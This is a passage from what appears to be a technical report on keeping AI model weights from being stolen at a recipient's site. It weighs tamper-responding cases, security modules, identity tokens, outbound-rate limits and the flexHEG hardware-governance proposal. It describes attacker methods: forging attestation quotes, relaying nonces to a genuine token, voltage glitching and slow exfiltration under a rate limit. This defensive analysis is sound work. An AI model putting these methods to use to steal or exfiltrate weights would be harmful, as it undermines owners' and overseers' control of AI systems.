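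*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tests radio monitoring of the whole case as an alternative to wrapping it in mesh. Antennas inside the case send and receive signals that bounce off everything in it, so a foreign object changes the received signal. To imitate probes, the researchers pushed metal needles through small holes in the lid of a working 19-inch server. They repeated the test on an empty aluminium box, because a real server's fans, temperature changes and electrical noise also disturb the signal. A GPU server would have much more of all three. The test also measures only whether the system detects a needle, which is easier than stopping an attacker who knows how the system works and tries to deceive it.

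A smaller enclosure could block the cheapest attacks. TEE.fail and DDRop both need access to the connection between the main processor and its memory, so a case around those parts alone would keep out the interposer. The GPUs could stay outside with their normal cooling. Their memory and radio emissions would be exposed, but attacks on those are much harder. An owner who wanted to ship a sealed server soon could reasonably start with this design.

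### A security module that holds the key

An owner can also leave the server as it is and send a small, well-protected device to sit beside it. For example, a security module could act as the key release service at a site with no outside network. Unlike an ordinary server under the recipient's control, a module can reject any policy that the owner hasn't signed.

This works only if the module checks the attestation quote itself. Many modules instead unwrap a key for any program with the right credentials. A recipient who runs the verifier on a separate computer can change the verifier and ask the module for the data key. The owner therefore needs a module that can run custom code and store the certificates and reference values internally. The module would also need periodic updates to its revocation lists, which a courier could bring as signed files.

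At an isolated site, the module could also count how often the server has loaded the model and renew daily leases without a courier.

But the module would accept a forged quote, as any other verifier would, and restricting the policy to one listed chip doesn't help when the recipient has that chip. After a release, the module can only refuse the next lease. Once the weights are readable on the GPU, the module protects only the copies that nobody has decrypted yet.

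The owner could go further and have the module decrypt the weights without releasing the data key. At 1 GB per second, a 1 TB model would take about 17 minutes to load. The decrypted weights would still end up in the server, but a thief who broke into the loader would have to copy the whole terabyte because the 32-byte key would not be there to steal.

### A TPM or token that identifies the machine

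A separate chip can give the owner a second way to check which machine is requesting the key. The chip can be a TPM on the server's motherboard, as in the DCEA design, or part of a removable token that the owner delivers in person. The owner registers the device's public key. At each release, the key release service sends a nonce and requires both the processor's quote and a signature from the device.

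A thief who has copied an attestation key to a laptop in another country would fail this test, because the laptop has no token.

The token adds much less assurance against the recipient, who has both the token and the server. The recipient can forge a quote, pass the owner's nonce to the genuine token and return both signatures. The token's signature covers the correct nonce but doesn't show which computer sent it. Soldering the token to the motherboard doesn't change this if the recipient controls the software that sends it requests or can attach wires to its connections.

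The owner would have to tie the device physically to the processor to make it useful against the recipient, for example by placing both in one tamper-responding enclosure. The assurance would then come mostly from the enclosure. A token also does not protect weights that are already on the GPU. If the recipient unplugs the token, the model keeps running until the next restart or lease renewal.

### A device that limits outbound data

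A device on the network link can still help after the server has decrypted the weights. It sits on the only cable that leaves the server and limits how much data can go out. The method exploits the difference in size between a model and its answers. At a limit of 1 MB per second, sending out a 1 TB model takes:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Text needs far less capacity than that. A server that produces 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends 40 kB per second. If the owner sets the limit at that rate, the same theft takes about 289 days and uses all the capacity customers need for their answers. In May 2025, Anthropic announced early limits of this kind on its own systems.

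The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. A thief could use a tenth of the 1 MB per second limit and take 116 days, with traffic that looks like ordinary answers. Rounding each weight from eight bits to four would halve the time but produce a less precise copy. The limit also has to apply to all traffic leaving the site combined, because ten servers with separate limits of 1 MB per second could together send the model out in about 28 hours.

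A software limit on an ordinary router's data rate is weak, since an intruder who takes over the router can raise it. A cable or converter that physically can't exceed a fixed rate has no such setting to change.

No usable limit on outbound data could stop the theft of the data key, which is 32 bytes and takes 32 microseconds to send at 1 MB per second. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only that key, so the limit is almost worthless while the key is in the VM. To make the limit effective, the owner has to either deliver the encrypted weights by hand, so that no copy exists outside the site, or use a security module that never releases the key. A remote thief then has to move nearly as much data as the full model contains.

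Neither measure stops the recipient from plugging a disk into the server or carrying a drive out of the building. An outbound limit therefore suits an owner who trusts the site's staff but worries about remote hackers. It would suit a place like Los Alamos or the owner's own data centre better than a customer the owner distrusts.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

If the owner put the outbound limit and the GPU inside the same sealed case, the recipient could no longer attach a disk between them. A 2025 proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, comes close to this. Petrie and Aarne wrote it for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. Its main purpose is to let AI developers prove claims about how they use their chips, such as how much computation went into a training run, without revealing their models. But Petrie and Aarne also include protection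 against data theft among its security goals.

The design adds a *guarantee processor* to an AI accelerator to check that the accelerator's activity follows agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* prevents people from removing or bypassing the processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor sits directly in the accelerator's data path. They suggest building it into the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to others, because a third party might be able to replace that controller without redesigning the GPU.

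The owner of the weights could use the same arrangement to control what leaves the accelerator. The guarantee processor could encrypt traffic to other approved accelerators and let only a small stream of answers out. The weights would still be readable in GPU memory, but the recipient would have to get through the enclosure to reach them. Of the devices discussed here, only this one could keep protecting weights from the recipient once they are on the GPU.

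Whether these devices add assurance depends on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking past use, because a country that tampered with thousands of chips would probably be caught. If the device has to enforce rules about future use, they want it to disable the accelerator before an attacker can extract its secrets. Protecting weights requires a response at least that fast, because a single successful theft is enough to leak them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes tamper protection as essential for every component of such a system.

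The proposal offers four ways to add these functions, and the quickest are the least secure:

- **Software** on the server's main processor could check the workload inside a TEE. This is the fastest to deploy, but it has the same physical weaknesses as the enclaves it relies on.
- **Firmware** on existing chips could require regular permission from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running, much like a lease on the weights. Someone with physical access may be able to bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.
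- **Retrofitted hardware** could go onto existing accelerators, but an attacker may find it easier to separate the two.
- **Integrated hardware** in the accelerator's chip or circuit board would be the hardest to remove, and needs the manufacturer's help.

Retrofitting also conflicts with the protection that Hopper GPUs already have. One of Petrie and Aarne's options is a device in a spare PCIe slot that reads the GPU's memory directly, but they note that confidential mode currently blocks such access. An owner of weights should want it to stay blocked, because a device that can read GPU memory can also copy the weights, and it would become part of the trusted computing base.

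Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding integrated hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in October 2026, the older chips would be displaced between mid-2030 and late 2034. An owner who wants to ship a few sealed servers doesn't need to wait for that, so only the first part of the estimate applies. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large deployments by 2027, but they published a design and a development plan, without tests of a sealed accelerator.

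In a separate effort, the Trustless TEE Initiative plans to protect the attestation key with a signing chip that doesn't store it, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The chip would regenerate the key from tiny variations in its own silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Developing the chip alone is a four-year research programme, and a complete TEE would take longer.

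### Five arrangements against four attackers

The table compares an enclave in a cloud with the main alternatives. The remote intruder comes in over a network and has no administrator rights. The host administrator has full control of the server's software but never opens the case. The sealed appliance contains an enclave, while the guarded site runs the model on ordinary servers, as Los Alamos probably does. In the last row, the intermediary devices are an outbound limit and a security module that never releases the data key.

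"T" marks a judgment based on published tests, and "A" marks one based on argument. Most of the tests found failures, partly because researchers tend to publish attacks that worked, so a cell without a "T" isn't necessarily safer or weaker than one with a "T".

| Arrangement | Remote intruder | Host administrator | Recipient with tools and time | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave in a cloud data centre | Good, unless the loader has a flaw (A) | Fair: researchers have broken several versions, and patches follow (T) | Good while the provider keeps the recipient away from the server (A) | Weak if the state can compel the provider (A) |
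| Enclave on the recipient's premises | Good, unless the loader has a flaw (A) | Fair, for the same reason (T) | Fails with about $1,000 of equipment (T) | Fails, since a state can repeat the same attacks (T) |
| Sealed appliance | Good, unless the loader has a flaw (A) | Fair, and better if the owner controls the firmware (A) | Ordinary seals fail (T); a tamper-responding case might hold, but is unproven on a GPU server (A) | Doubtful (A) |
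| Air-gapped site under guard, without an enclave | Strong (A) | None: the administrator can read the weights (A) | None if the guards work for the recipient (A) | Fair against a foreign state, none against the site's own government (A) |
| Enclave plus intermediary devices | Strong: the thief has to move the whole model through a slow link (A) | Fair: the module protects the key, but the enclave's flaws remain (T) | Poor: the enclave fails (T), and the recipient can bypass the outbound limit (A) | Poor with physical access, better against remote theft (A) |
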